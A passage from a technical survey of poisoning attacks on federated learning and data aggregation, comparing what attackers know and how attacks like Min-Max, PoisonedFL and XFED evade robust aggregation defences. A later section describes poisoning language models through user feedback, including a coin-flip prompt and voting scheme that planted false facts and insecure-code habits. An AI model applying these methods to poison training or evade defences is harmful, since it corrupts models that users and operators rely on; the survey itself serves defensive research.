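Shejwalkar and colleagues compare two attackers that differ in capability as well as knowledge, but the tests with and without defences help separate the effects of these two differences.

When the server simply averages updates, an attacker who only wants to ruin the model gains little from knowing the parameters. An update of random numbers multiplied by $10^{20}$ would presumably work just as well. Chen and colleagues include an attack that sends only random noise in their collection, but they don't report results for it. The white-box attacker's advantage here comes from being able to send any update.

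A data poisoner lacks that ability even with perfect knowledge. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training example can produce a slope of 50, let alone $10^{20}$.

In the tests where the server limited the size of updates, the white-box attacker did a point of damage or less. Knowledge of the model should matter more under such a limit, because the attacker can choose only an update's direction and can use the current parameters to calculate which direction does the most harm. But the limit restricts a few clients so much that even a well-aimed update has little effect. The attacks had more effect with 10% of clients, so knowledge might help more when an attacker controls that many.

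One of their experiments changes only what the attacker knows. The attacker who trains a surrogate model to choose wrong labels either knows the global model's architecture or has to guess it. On FEMNIST, the global model was LeNet, an old and small image classifier, and the attacker who guessed used a different small network. The attack did less damage with the wrong architecture. The attacker's clients and powers were the same in both cases, so the difference in damage is entirely due to knowledge, although this is knowledge of the architecture and not the parameters.

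Bi and colleagues compare two attackers with the same stated knowledge. Both are white-box, and the server simply averages the updates. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points. For model poisoning, it uses the most damaging of the three methods tested.

| Malicious clients | Spam, label flipping | Spam, model poisoning | Malware, label flipping | Malware, model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
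| 1% | 0.08 | 1.52 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 1.77 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 98.58 | 2.01 | 8.01 | 1.76 |

Model poisoning does more harm when the attacker has few clients, but label flipping does far more harm when they have many. (A loss of 98.58 points means that the spam detector got nearly every message wrong, which is odd when most clients were honest.) The model-poisoning methods keep each malicious update close to the honest ones so that it can pass a filter, but the server had no filter, so this restraint didn't help the attacker. A white-box attacker who uses their access to stay hidden can therefore do less damage than one who never looks at the model.

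### The TFLlib measurements

Chen and colleagues built TFLlib, a software library for simulating attacks on federated learning, to measure how much the usual assumptions exaggerate the risk. They ran six backdoor attacks, including model replacement, on images, text and tabular data. Between 1 and 10 of the 100 clients were malicious. The server selected 10 clients per round and used federated averaging without any defence.

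Chen and colleagues object most to studies that guarantee the attacker a place in every round. To be 99% sure of getting at least four of the ten places in a round, an attacker has to compromise about 70 of the 100 clients. (Chen and colleagues give 71, which treats the ten choices as independent. If the server picks ten different clients, 69 are enough.) The attacker needs far fewer clients to keep track of the model, since a single selected client receives all the parameters. An attacker with 36 clients would have the current model in 99% of rounds but would often have fewer than four clients selected to send updates.

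In the "practical" simulations, the clients also have different mixes of data, slower devices do less training, and some updates never arrive because the connection fails. In the "ideal" simulations, the clients are alike and every update arrives, although FEMNIST keeps its original division of data.

Chen and colleagues averaged the backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training, and recorded how much it varied and how well the model still did its main task. Many studies instead report the success rate after the final round, which may happen to be a good one for the attacker.

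Several of the attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack stayed consistently effective while three others, including model replacement, had much lower success rates. Adding malicious clients didn't always help the attacker. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, an attack reached a high success rate with one particular number of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same number, so the operator would have noticed.

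Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR10 and two text datasets, with at most ten malicious clients, none of which was guaranteed to take part in any round.

The poor results for model replacement are hard to interpret. The attack depends on scaling up the update, which Chen and colleagues exclude from their practical threat model because it visibly harms the model's normal performance. They don't give the scaling factors they used, so the attack may have failed because of the conditions or because they had weakened it.

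The comparison between ideal and practical conditions also may not isolate the effect of random selection. The description of the set-up defines the two conditions by how much the clients differ and doesn't mention any difference in how the server selected them. If selection was random in both, the measured fall comes from uneven data, slow devices and lost updates, and the effect of random selection is an argument supported by the calculation of 71 clients, not a measured result.

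In either case, the fall comes from the attackers' reduced capability, not from their knowing less about the global model. They have fewer opportunities to contribute and less control over when those opportunities come, and their updates may not arrive. The malicious clients in TFLlib still receive the parameters whenever the server selects them, as they would in an idealised study. Chen and colleagues do remove the attackers' knowledge of honest clients' updates, but they associate access to those updates mainly with attacks that degrade the model generally, and they report results only for backdoors.

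## Knowledge beyond the global model: other clients' updates and the aggregation rule

A malicious client that holds the global model can calculate how to change it, and needs to know little else if the server averages whatever it receives. A defended server compares the updates with one another and discards or shrinks the ones that stand out, so the attacker also has to estimate what the honest updates look like and make its own resemble them.

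### Full and partial knowledge

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) defines two levels of attacker knowledge about clients. ("Byzantine-robust" rules are meant to tolerate clients that send arbitrary updates.) An attacker with full knowledge has every client's training data and local model, while an attacker with partial knowledge has them only for the clients they control. Both receive the global model.

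Partial knowledge helps because an attacker can first train honestly on a compromised client, treat the resulting clean update as a sample of what other clients will send, and then construct a malicious update.

The attacker may or may not know the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues point out that a provider might publish it to win users' trust. In their attack, the attacker works out which way the honest updates would move the model and pushes it the opposite way as far as the rule allows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this raised the error rate from 11% to 75% under Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

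In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, combined the two kinds of knowledge into the four types of attacker that also appear in Shejwalkar's dissertation:

| | Knows the aggregation rule | Does not know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the honest updates | agr-updates | updates-only |
| Does not know the honest updates | agr-only | agnostic |

("Agr" stands for aggregation rule.) Attackers who can't see the honest updates use clean updates from their own clients instead.

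### What the rule tells an attacker

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule knows whether it needs to disguise its update. Suppose four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and one malicious client wants to make the aggregate as low as possible. Without the malicious client, the mean and the median are both 1.05.

| Malicious update | Mean | Median | Mean of the updates within 0.3 of the median |
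|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| −1,000 | −199.16 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

The attacker's best update against a plain mean is the most extreme number they can send. All three updates have the same effect if the server uses the median. The filter in the last column rejects everything below 0.7, and the attacker has to know both the filter and the honest updates to find that limit. An attacker who knows neither might send 0.9 to be safe, which does far less damage than it could have if the server uses the mean.

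An attacker can beat some aggregation rules without seeing any honest updates. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, attacked several newer defences, including centered clipping, which shortens any update above a fixed length. An attacker who knows that limit can send an update of exactly that length. FLAME, another of these defences, sets its limit at the median length of the round's updates and discards updates that point in an unusual direction. To beat it, the attacker needs the honest updates or a good estimate of them.

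An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can design an attack for one rule and hope it works on others. Fang and colleagues found that their updates also worked against other rules, to varying degrees, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that the same attack has no noticeable effect unless the attacker knows the rule.

### Staying as close as the honest updates are to each other

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed an attack for the agnostic attacker, which they call Min-Max. It relies on the fact that most defences look for updates that lie far from the rest. The attacker starts from the mean of the clean updates they know, $\bar b$, and moves away from it in a harmful direction $p$:

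$$m = \bar b + \gamma p \quad\text{with}\quad \max_i \lVert m - b_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert b_i - b_j \rVert$$

Here $m$ is the malicious update and the $b_i$ are the clean ones. The attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that keeps $m$ no farther from any clean update than the two most distant clean updates are from each other. The direction $p$ might be the opposite of $\bar b$.

Suppose four clients have clean updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is 1.05 and the largest gap between any two updates is 0.3. An attacker who wants to submit a lower value must stay within 0.3 of the highest update, 1.2, so they can go as low as 0.9. If the attacker controls two of the four clients and sees only their clean updates, 1.0 and 1.1, the mean is still 1.05, but the largest gap appears to be 0.1, so the attacker goes no lower than 1.0.

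If both malicious clients send the chosen value and the server takes the mean, the result is 0.975 with full knowledge and 1.025 with partial knowledge. Without an attack it would be 1.05, so the attack shifts the mean three times as far with full knowledge as with partial knowledge.

This example makes the attack look weaker than it is on a real network, because in one dimension the attacker can't go outside the honest range. Suppose each update consists of 10,000 numbers, and each number in an honest update varies independently around the mean by about 0.1. An honest update then lies about 10 from the mean (0.1 × √10,000), and two honest updates lie about 14.1 apart. A malicious update can move 10 away from the mean in one chosen direction and still be about 14.1 from each honest one. Honest updates vary by only about 0.1 in that direction, so the attacker can move a hundred times as far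 without breaking the limit.

High dimension also makes partial knowledge more useful. In this example, nearly every pair of updates is about 14.1 apart, so an attacker can estimate that distance from a few clean updates. An attacker who used ten of their own would produce a malicious update about 14.8 from the other clients' updates, only 5% over the limit. The estimate would be worse if the attacker's clients had unusual data.

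### What each kind of knowledge was worth in 2021

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured how far accuracy fell when an attacker controlled 20% of the clients. The table shows the strongest attack they designed for each type of attacker, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Data and rule | Accuracy without attack | Knows both | Knows only the rule | Knows only the updates | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
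| CIFAR10, Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR10, trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR10, median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 69.3% | 30.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-krum | 86.6% | 78.8 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| FEMNIST, median | 77.1% | 30.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 19.8 |

On CIFAR10, an attacker who knew the aggregation rule lost less than two points by not seeing the honest updates. The attacker lost more by not knowing the rule, about 13 points in the case of Krum. On FEMNIST, an attacker who knew the rule lost between 12 and 27 points by not seeing the honest updates.

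The likely reason is how the data were divided. The CIFAR10 images were spread evenly among the clients, so the attacker's clean updates resembled everyone else's. Each FEMNIST client has one person's handwriting, which says less about the others. (The server also selected only 60 of 3,400 FEMNIST clients per round, which may account for part of the difference.)

In all three FEMNIST rows, the attacker who knew only the aggregation rule did worse than the one who knew neither the rule nor the other clients' updates. An attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so the attacks tailored to the rule were not the best possible. Chance may also have played a part, since each figure is the average of only three training runs.

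In another CIFAR10 test, the server selected only 10 of the 50 clients per round. The best-informed attacker's effect on the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 points to 14.0, a much larger drop than any caused by lack of knowledge on CIFAR10. Knowing the updates also mattered more under Krum, where the attacker who knew both the updates and the aggregation rule did 34.0 points of damage and the one who knew only the rule did 15.8. The latter may have had too few clean updates to work from, since a typical round included only about two malicious clients.

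### Fake clients that hold no data

Partial knowledge requires real clients with real data. Inventing clients is easier, for instance by running many simulated Android phones on a laptop. These fake clients receive the global model, but they have no honest data from which to compute a clean update.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tested whether an attacker without access to honest clients' updates could estimate them from the global model. Their attacker watched 40 rounds, reconstructed artificial training examples from the successive global models, and used those examples to compute the estimates. On MNIST with median aggregation, the error rate was 4.7% without an attack. Min-Max raised it to 8.5% when it used every honest client's model, but only to 4.8% when it used the artificial examples. With the trimmed mean,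 the artificial examples were nearly as effective, producing an error rate of 5.4% compared with 5.7% for the honest clients' models.

Xie and colleagues then designed PoisonedFL, an attack that doesn't need honest updates or the aggregation rule. They had noticed that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out because the direction is recalculated every round. In Fang and colleagues' attack, more than 40% of the signs in the malicious update flipped from one round to the next during the last 1,500 or so rounds. An attacker who moves a parameter by 0.01 per round for 1,000 rounds shifts it by 10 if the direction stays the same, but typically by about 0.4 if the direction reverses at random in 40% of the rounds.

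PoisonedFL therefore decides at random, once, whether to push each parameter up or down, and keeps to that choice throughout training. A large enough move in almost any random direction ruins a neural network. The attacker then has to decide how hard to push, and uses the changes in the global model to do so:

1. The attacker takes the global model's last change and subtracts an estimate of their own contribution. The remainder shows roughly how much honest clients are changing each parameter, and the attacker copies those proportions.
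2. The attacker sets the overall size of the update to a multiple of the global model's last change, starting at eight.
3. The attacker checks whether the model's movement over the last 50 rounds matches the chosen directions more often than chance would explain. If it doesn't, the server is probably filtering out the updates, and the attacker reduces the multiple by 30%.

The check can detect a small excess of matches. With 10,000 parameters, about 5,000 would match by chance, and roughly 5,120 would pass the test at the 1% level that Xie and colleagues use. The attacker can therefore tell whether an unknown defence is working without learning what it is.

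They ran the attack with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a tenth of them each round. The table gives error rates on MNIST. FLTrust is a defence that compares each update with one the server computes on a small, trusted dataset.

| Defence | No attack | Min-Max, using all honest updates | PoisonedFL, using none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-krum | 2.1% | 6.2% | 75.3% |
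| Median | 4.7% | 8.5% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 5.7% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.6% | 88.6% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% |

The attacker who knew less usually did far more damage, because they used the repeated rounds better. There were occasional exceptions. On the Purchase data with the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack, which used knowledge of all the honest updates and the aggregation rule, produced an error rate of 70%, compared with 54% for PoisonedFL.

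Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their attack suits systems that anyone can join. A group of hospitals would check a new member before admitting it.

### Attackers who do not talk to each other

In PoisonedFL, one person controls all the fake clients. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider malware that infects many genuine devices and works separately on each. They argue that if an attack needs 20% of a million clients, the attacker would have to coordinate 200,000 devices, which would take a lot of resources and be easy to notice. In their attack, each infected device knows only its own data and the global models it has received.

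Each device computes a clean update and shifts it in the opposite direction. It chooses the size of the shift from past changes in the global model. For every parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. The size of the shift is the norm of the vector of these sums.

The method assumes that the global model takes larger steps when honest clients disagree more, which need not be true. Honest updates spaced evenly from 0.9 to 1.2 have the same range as updates spaced evenly from −0.1 to 0.2, but the global step is 1.05 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Two consecutive models show the combined result of the updates but not how widely they varied.

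The method nevertheless worked well in many of the tests by Mouri and colleagues, in which 20% of the clients were malicious. On MNIST, the stronger of XFED's two versions lowered the model's accuracy by 79 points under FLAME, compared with 34 for a Min-Max attack whose clients shared their clean updates. Under Multi-krum, the losses were 12.5 and 9.1 points respectively. Against the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack, in which the adversary knew the rule, lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 15 for XFED.

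PoisonedFL did poorly in the same tests. It lowered the MNIST model's accuracy by only 3.6 points under FLAME, although its designers had reported a rise in error of about 86 points. The settings differ, and one explanation may be that PoisonedFL's small pushes need many rounds to add up. Its designers' MNIST experiment lasted well over 1,500 rounds, while XFED's Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments ran for about 250. The results for FLTrust also differ between the two studies. PoisonedFL defeated it in its designers' tests, but XFED lowered accuracy by only 7 points against it on MNIST. Each study found its own attack to be the strongest overall, so neither ranking is very reliable without an independent comparison.

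XFED also seems better suited to hospitals than to phones, because each attacking device needs a long series of global models. Mouri and colleagues describe a server that sends every version to all clients. In their simulation of a phone-based system, the server selects 500 of 50,000 clients per round. If it sent the model only to those 500, an infected phone would receive about one version in a hundred, and getting the rest from other infected phones would violate the independence that defines the attack.

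### When clients add noise to their updates

Under local differential privacy, each client adds random noise to what it sends, so that nobody, including the server, can learn much about its data. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, distinguish three levels of knowledge in this setting:

| Level | Knows the number of honest clients | Sees their noisy updates |
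|---|---|---|
| Local | no | no |
| Partial | yes | no |
| Global | yes | yes |

"Partial knowledge" therefore means something different here than it does for Fang and colleagues, whose partial-knowledge attacker sees data from compromised clients. All the attackers in this study have that data.

An attacker with local knowledge trains a compromised client's model to increase its error. An attacker who also knows the number of clients can use a version of model replacement, in which the malicious clients estimate the honest clients' models by training once on their own data, then exaggerate their updates so that averaging produces a model of their choice.

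Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The figures below are error rates for one of the three noise-adding methods they studied, with malicious clients that add the required noise as honest ones do:

| Server's rule | Malicious clients | No attack | Local knowledge | Also knows the number of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10% | 22.4% | 55.9% | 90.0% |
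| Multi-krum | 15% | 22.4% | 30.6% | 22.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 15% | 22.2% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Knowing the number of clients made the attack much stronger against an undefended server. That knowledge was useless against Multi-krum, presumably because the exaggerated updates stood out and the server discarded them.

Attackers with global knowledge did better against defended servers. They kept their updates within the range of the honest ones and, controlling 15% of the clients, pushed the error rate above 50% under the trimmed mean. The noise in the updates hides a client's data but doesn't prevent this attack, because the server compares the noisy updates and the attacker only has to match those.

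The attacker must still obtain the noisy updates, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts them on the way to the server. Ordinary encryption of that connection would prevent this, so the attacker would have to break into the server or the other clients instead.

### Full knowledge as an upper bound

The same objection applies to every attack that uses honest clients' updates. Federated learning is designed so that those clients don't have to share their data, and an attacker who could read every device would have little need to estimate anything.

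Fang and colleagues concede that attackers rarely have full knowledge in practice, and say they assume it to estimate the most damage an attack could do. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr add that this assumption lets an operator test an aggregation rule severely. A rule that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less.

This reply is valid if the fully informed attacker has the same capabilities as the realistic one and uses the extra knowledge as well as possible. Kloft and Laskov's limit on how far an attacker can move a centroid detector meets both conditions, because they derived it for the best possible attack. Experiments with one particular attack usually don't meet both. Under Multi-krum on MNIST, Min-Max raised the error rate to 6% knowing all the honest updates, while PoisonedFL raised it to 75% without knowing any. A fully informed attacker could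 also have run PoisonedFL, so the upper bound was at least 75%, not 6%.

A high upper bound is also a poor guide to the damage ordinary attackers do. On FEMNIST with Krum, the model lost 30 points when the attacker knew both the updates and the rule, and 8 when the attacker knew neither. An operator who saw only the larger figure might reject a rule that works fairly well against the attackers it will face.

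### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. A and B share the number 40, A and C share −15, and B and C share 22:

| Client | Update | Calculation | What the server receives |
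|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 + 40 − 15 | 26.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 − 40 + 22 | −17.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 + 15 − 22 | −7.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

The random numbers cancel in the total, so the server can update the model without learning what any client contributed. An attacker who intercepts the messages or breaks into the server doesn't learn this either. This removes the most plausible ways of getting full knowledge other than by compromising the other clients.

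Secure aggregation does not hide the global model, which the clients need for training. Malicious clients still receive the parameters and can compute clean updates on their own data. They can also compare successive models, which is all that PoisonedFL and XFED need. An attacker who knows the total of all updates can subtract their own contribution to get the sum of the honest updates, but not the individual updates unless there is only one honest client.

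Secure aggregation also makes it harder for the server to defend against poisoning. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all compare individual updates, which the server can no longer see. Unless clients must prove that their updates are within a permitted size, the server can't tell an update of size 30 from one of size 1, so an attacker doesn't need to know what honest updates look like.

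## Whether the training setting decides what the adversary knows

Studies of federated learning usually give the attacker the parameters, and it is natural to think of an attacker under data aggregation as someone who can at best send queries. Both pictures fit many real systems, but neither follows from where the training takes place. What attackers know depends on who receives the trained model, and what they can do depends on what the server accepts from contributors. An operator can decide these things separately, which gives four combinations:

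| | Contributors submit data | Contributors submit updates |
|---|---|---|
| Clients receive the parameters | F-Secure's detector, if clients sent raw events for the server to count | Google's Gboard keyboard |
| The server keeps the parameters | Composer, a coding model trained on its users' reactions | Cronus, a proposed scheme in which clients send predictions |

Gboard and Composer fit the usual pairing. The other two don't, and even Composer turns out to be less clear-cut than it looks.

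### Collecting data and shipping the model

If F-Secure's clients sent raw events instead of counts, the server would compute the same global table and could still return it to everyone. The attacker would then contribute only data but still know all the parameters, and could plan much the same attacks. However, they could no longer report a negative count, and they would have to invent 66 separate launches instead of writing 66 in a table.

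With a neural network, the attacker also has to extract the parameters from the device, which can be as hard as for a federated client. The extracted model is the version from the day of release. An operator that collects data has no technical reason to send out intermediate versions, so if it retrains nightly and releases monthly, the attacker's copy is about 30 updates old by the end of the month.

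### Building a service on an open model

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks for regressions and releases the result. This is online training under data aggregation, and users see the model's output but not its parameters.

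However, an attacker may have the parameters it started from. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says that Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, an openly released model, and Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint. (Jackson and colleagues report gains for Composer 1.5 and name no base model, so it isn't certain that the feedback cycle has run on a version with an open starting point.)

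Someone who holds only the base model is a weak adversary, because the base model is not a recent round of the current model. But they are better off than most weak adversaries, because the old parameters can indicate which of several models is the current one when queries cannot. In the earlier model with output $abx$, queries cannot distinguish $a = 2$, $b = 3$ from $a = 1$, $b = 6$, although the two versions react differently to the same poison. Suppose the operator started from a released model with $a = 2$ and $b = 2.9$, then fine-tuned it until it gave 6 for $x = 1$. An attacker who has the released version and can query the current one would guess that $a$ is still near 2 and $b$ near 3, and would predict the effect of the poison almost exactly.

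The adversary's guess about the model gets less accurate as training moves the model away from its starting point. Cursor built Composer 2 by continuing Kimi K2.5's pretraining with an emphasis on code and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning, so a copy of Kimi K2.5 probably only roughly approximates Composer 2.

### Poisoning a language model through feedback

Users who give feedback have less control than most data poisoners, because the model writes the text and they can only react to it. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how they might still do harm by repeatedly eliciting undesirable replies and rewarding them with a "thumbs up", without access to the company's internal systems.

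Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attack of this kind by a single ordinary user, who chooses prompts, sees the replies and votes on them. This is a weak adversary. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give one of two replies. One is true, and the other is the claim they want to plant, for instance that a "wag" is an African animal.
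2. They add the question that they want the model to get wrong, "What is a wag?"
3. They vote for the false reply when it appears and against the true one.
4. The operator trains the model on these votes along with everyone else's.

The coin instruction sets the probability of the false reply near one half on almost any model that follows instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the parameters. If the model never gave the false reply, the attacker would have nothing to vote for, and if it always did, the vote would change the model little. A strong adversary could instead calculate the probability from the parameters and adjust the prompt. With the coin instruction, GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, and the two smaller models that Hillel and colleagues tested gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

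They then trained the smaller models, which have about 7 billion parameters, on simulated feedback. When 200 of 2,000 examples came from the attacker, the model picked the false claim about wags in 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. For fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For wags and financial news, the model reverted to its original answers with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, as the model left out a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overwriting a fact it has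 learned. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that learns from pairs of replies. They call the results comparable, but the figures they give are only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. That may not hold for a service like Composer. Cursor seems to compute each adjustment from a very large batch, so one user's contribution would barely affect the average.

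In other studies of preference poisoning, the attacker usually sees the training data, which an ordinary user doesn't:

- *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) has the attacker train a model of their own on the clean preference data, then poison the pairs that this model scores highest. The model is a surrogate, and the attacker can build it only because they have the data.
- In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker chooses which labels to flip in a fixed dataset of preferences. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also restricts the attacker to flipping labels, and calculates the minimal cost of steering the reward model, which scores replies during training, towards a chosen target.
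- The attacker in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) knows the clean dataset, the reference model, the learning method and the whole environment, and adds new preferences.

Even with this much knowledge, an attacker may need a lot of poisoned data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who injects preferences may need a large number of them.

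All of these attackers operate under data aggregation, and their knowledge ranges from a few replies to nearly everything about the training.

### Federated learning without shared parameters

Federated learning can also leave clients without the global parameters. In *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019), each client trains its own model on private data and sends the server its predictions on a public, unlabelled dataset. The server combines the predictions and sends back the result, which each client uses to fine-tune its model. The clients' models can have different architectures because no parameters are exchanged.

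Cronus has no single global model, so there are no global parameters for an attacker to know. A malicious client sees the clients' combined predictions on a fixed set of inputs, which is less than a weak adversary sees if it can choose the inputs. But the client can use its own model as a surrogate, because it has trained that model to agree with the combined predictions.

Chang and colleagues attacked Cronus with nearly as many malicious clients as its aggregation rule is meant to tolerate. The strongest attack lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 2.1%, depending on the dataset. Every rule they tested for ordinary federated learning failed against at least one attack, and in some cases the model did no better than guessing.

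They attribute this to clients submitting far fewer numbers, not to the attacker's ignorance of the parameters. The size of the malicious shift an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 100 for the earlier update of 10,000 numbers but only about three for a prediction in a ten-class task. Having fewer dimensions also makes a better aggregation rule practical to compute. The rule in Cronus has an error bound that does not grow with the number of dimensions, but its computation grows with their cube, from about a thousand operations for ten dimensions to about a trillion for 10,000.

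Trusted hardware would hide the model in another way. Some processors have a sealed area that the device's owner can't read or alter, and that can prove to a server which program it is running. A client could train the global model inside this area and send the server an encrypted update. The owner would then see neither the parameters nor the update. They couldn't change the update either, and could only choose which data go in. The client still submits updates, but as long as the seal holds, its owner has the powers of a data poisoner and the knowledge of a no-box adversary. (If the same device also answers queries with the model, the owner is a weak adversary.)

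Encryption alone would hide the parameters without restricting the updates. Suppose clients receive an encrypted model, and the encryption lets them add and multiply by known numbers without decrypting it. Client A has a weight of 0.1 and wants the global parameter $G$ to be 5.0, so it needs to send $10 \times (5 - G)$. It can calculate this on the encrypted $G$ and submit the right update without learning that $G$ is 2.0 or that the update is 30. To do this with a real network, the attacker would need a complete replacement model, trained without looking at the global one.

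### Whether data can do what updates can

If two attackers know the same things, the one who can submit updates should do at least as much harm as the one who can submit only data, but the size of the gap is less obvious. Hillel and colleagues give one measure of how much the attacker's means of access matters, although both of their attackers submitted data and neither used the model's parameters. When the attacker could write the poisoned training examples directly, the model picked the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. With the same share of poisoned data, an attacker who used prompts and votes got the model to pick the false answer in 65% of the multiple-choice questions and had no lasting effect on the open-ended ones.

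Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in some systems the gap between data and updates disappears. They study personalised federated learning, where every user $n$ has their own model $\theta_n$ and a global model $\rho$ connects them. In one common version, the system minimises

$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

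Here $L_n$ is the error of user $n$'s model on their data $D_n$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the global model and the users' models pull on each other. The theorem concerns an attacker with a target for the global model. If they could reach it by sending false gradients, there is also a dataset that brings the global model as close to the target as they like, and the reverse is true as well. The proof requires four conditions:

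- Each user's loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in separate valleys.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The attacker's false gradients settle down to a fixed value.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the model that their data describe. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning.

Suppose ten honest users have models fixed at 2, and an attacker wants the global model to be 5. By the formula above, the global model is the average of all eleven models, so the attacker's own model has to be 35, because (10 × 2 + 35) / 11 = 5. An attacker who can send gradients keeps sending the one that a model of 35 would produce. An attacker who can send only data supplies examples in which the answer is 35 times the input. By the last condition, honest training on enough of these examples will give the attacker a model close to 35, which brings the global model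 close to 5.

In linear regression, a single example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its answer in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple outlier filter might catch it. The attacker could use examples of ordinary size instead, but the number needed also grows with the square of the number of users. A server that limited both the size of examples and how many each user may send would therefore block both versions of the attack.

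The theorem guarantees that a harmful dataset exists but doesn't specify what is in it. To arrive at 35, the attacker has to know that the honest users are pulling towards 2. Farhadkhani and colleagues' attacker infers this from the global model. It takes the difference between two successive versions, divides by the learning rate and subtracts its own contribution, much as client A did in the three-client example. The remainder estimates what everyone else will send next. The attacker uses this estimate to find the gradient that holds the global model at the target, and then works out data that would produce that gradient. A contributor who never sees the model could do the same damage in principle, but would need some other way to find the right examples.

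In a test on MNIST with ten honest users and 60,000 honest images, the attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. With 2,000 poisoned images, the model learned the false labels. Some of those images had pixel values outside the normal range, and staying within the range took many more images to get the same effect. The attack failed when the system used the plain distance between the models instead of its square. Each user then has equal influence however far away their model is, so in the example above, one attacker can't outweigh ten honest users.

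Farhadkhani and colleagues present their result as an answer to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had argued that attacks with altered updates are unrealistic. It is a good answer for systems that meet the theorem's conditions, but Shejwalkar and colleagues were mostly concerned with neural networks, and the loss of a deep network isn't convex. Swapping two neurons in the same layer doesn't change any output, so a user's data don't even determine a unique set of parameters. The theorem covers at most the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed.

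### Searching for data with a harmful gradient

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tries the same idea on whole neural networks. It gives the same knowledge and opportunities to two attackers, one that submits gradients and one that submits images. Both know the current parameters, the training algorithm and the aggregation rule, and both can prepare a new contribution at every training step. Neither sees the honest data in the current batch, but each has a separate set of similar images.

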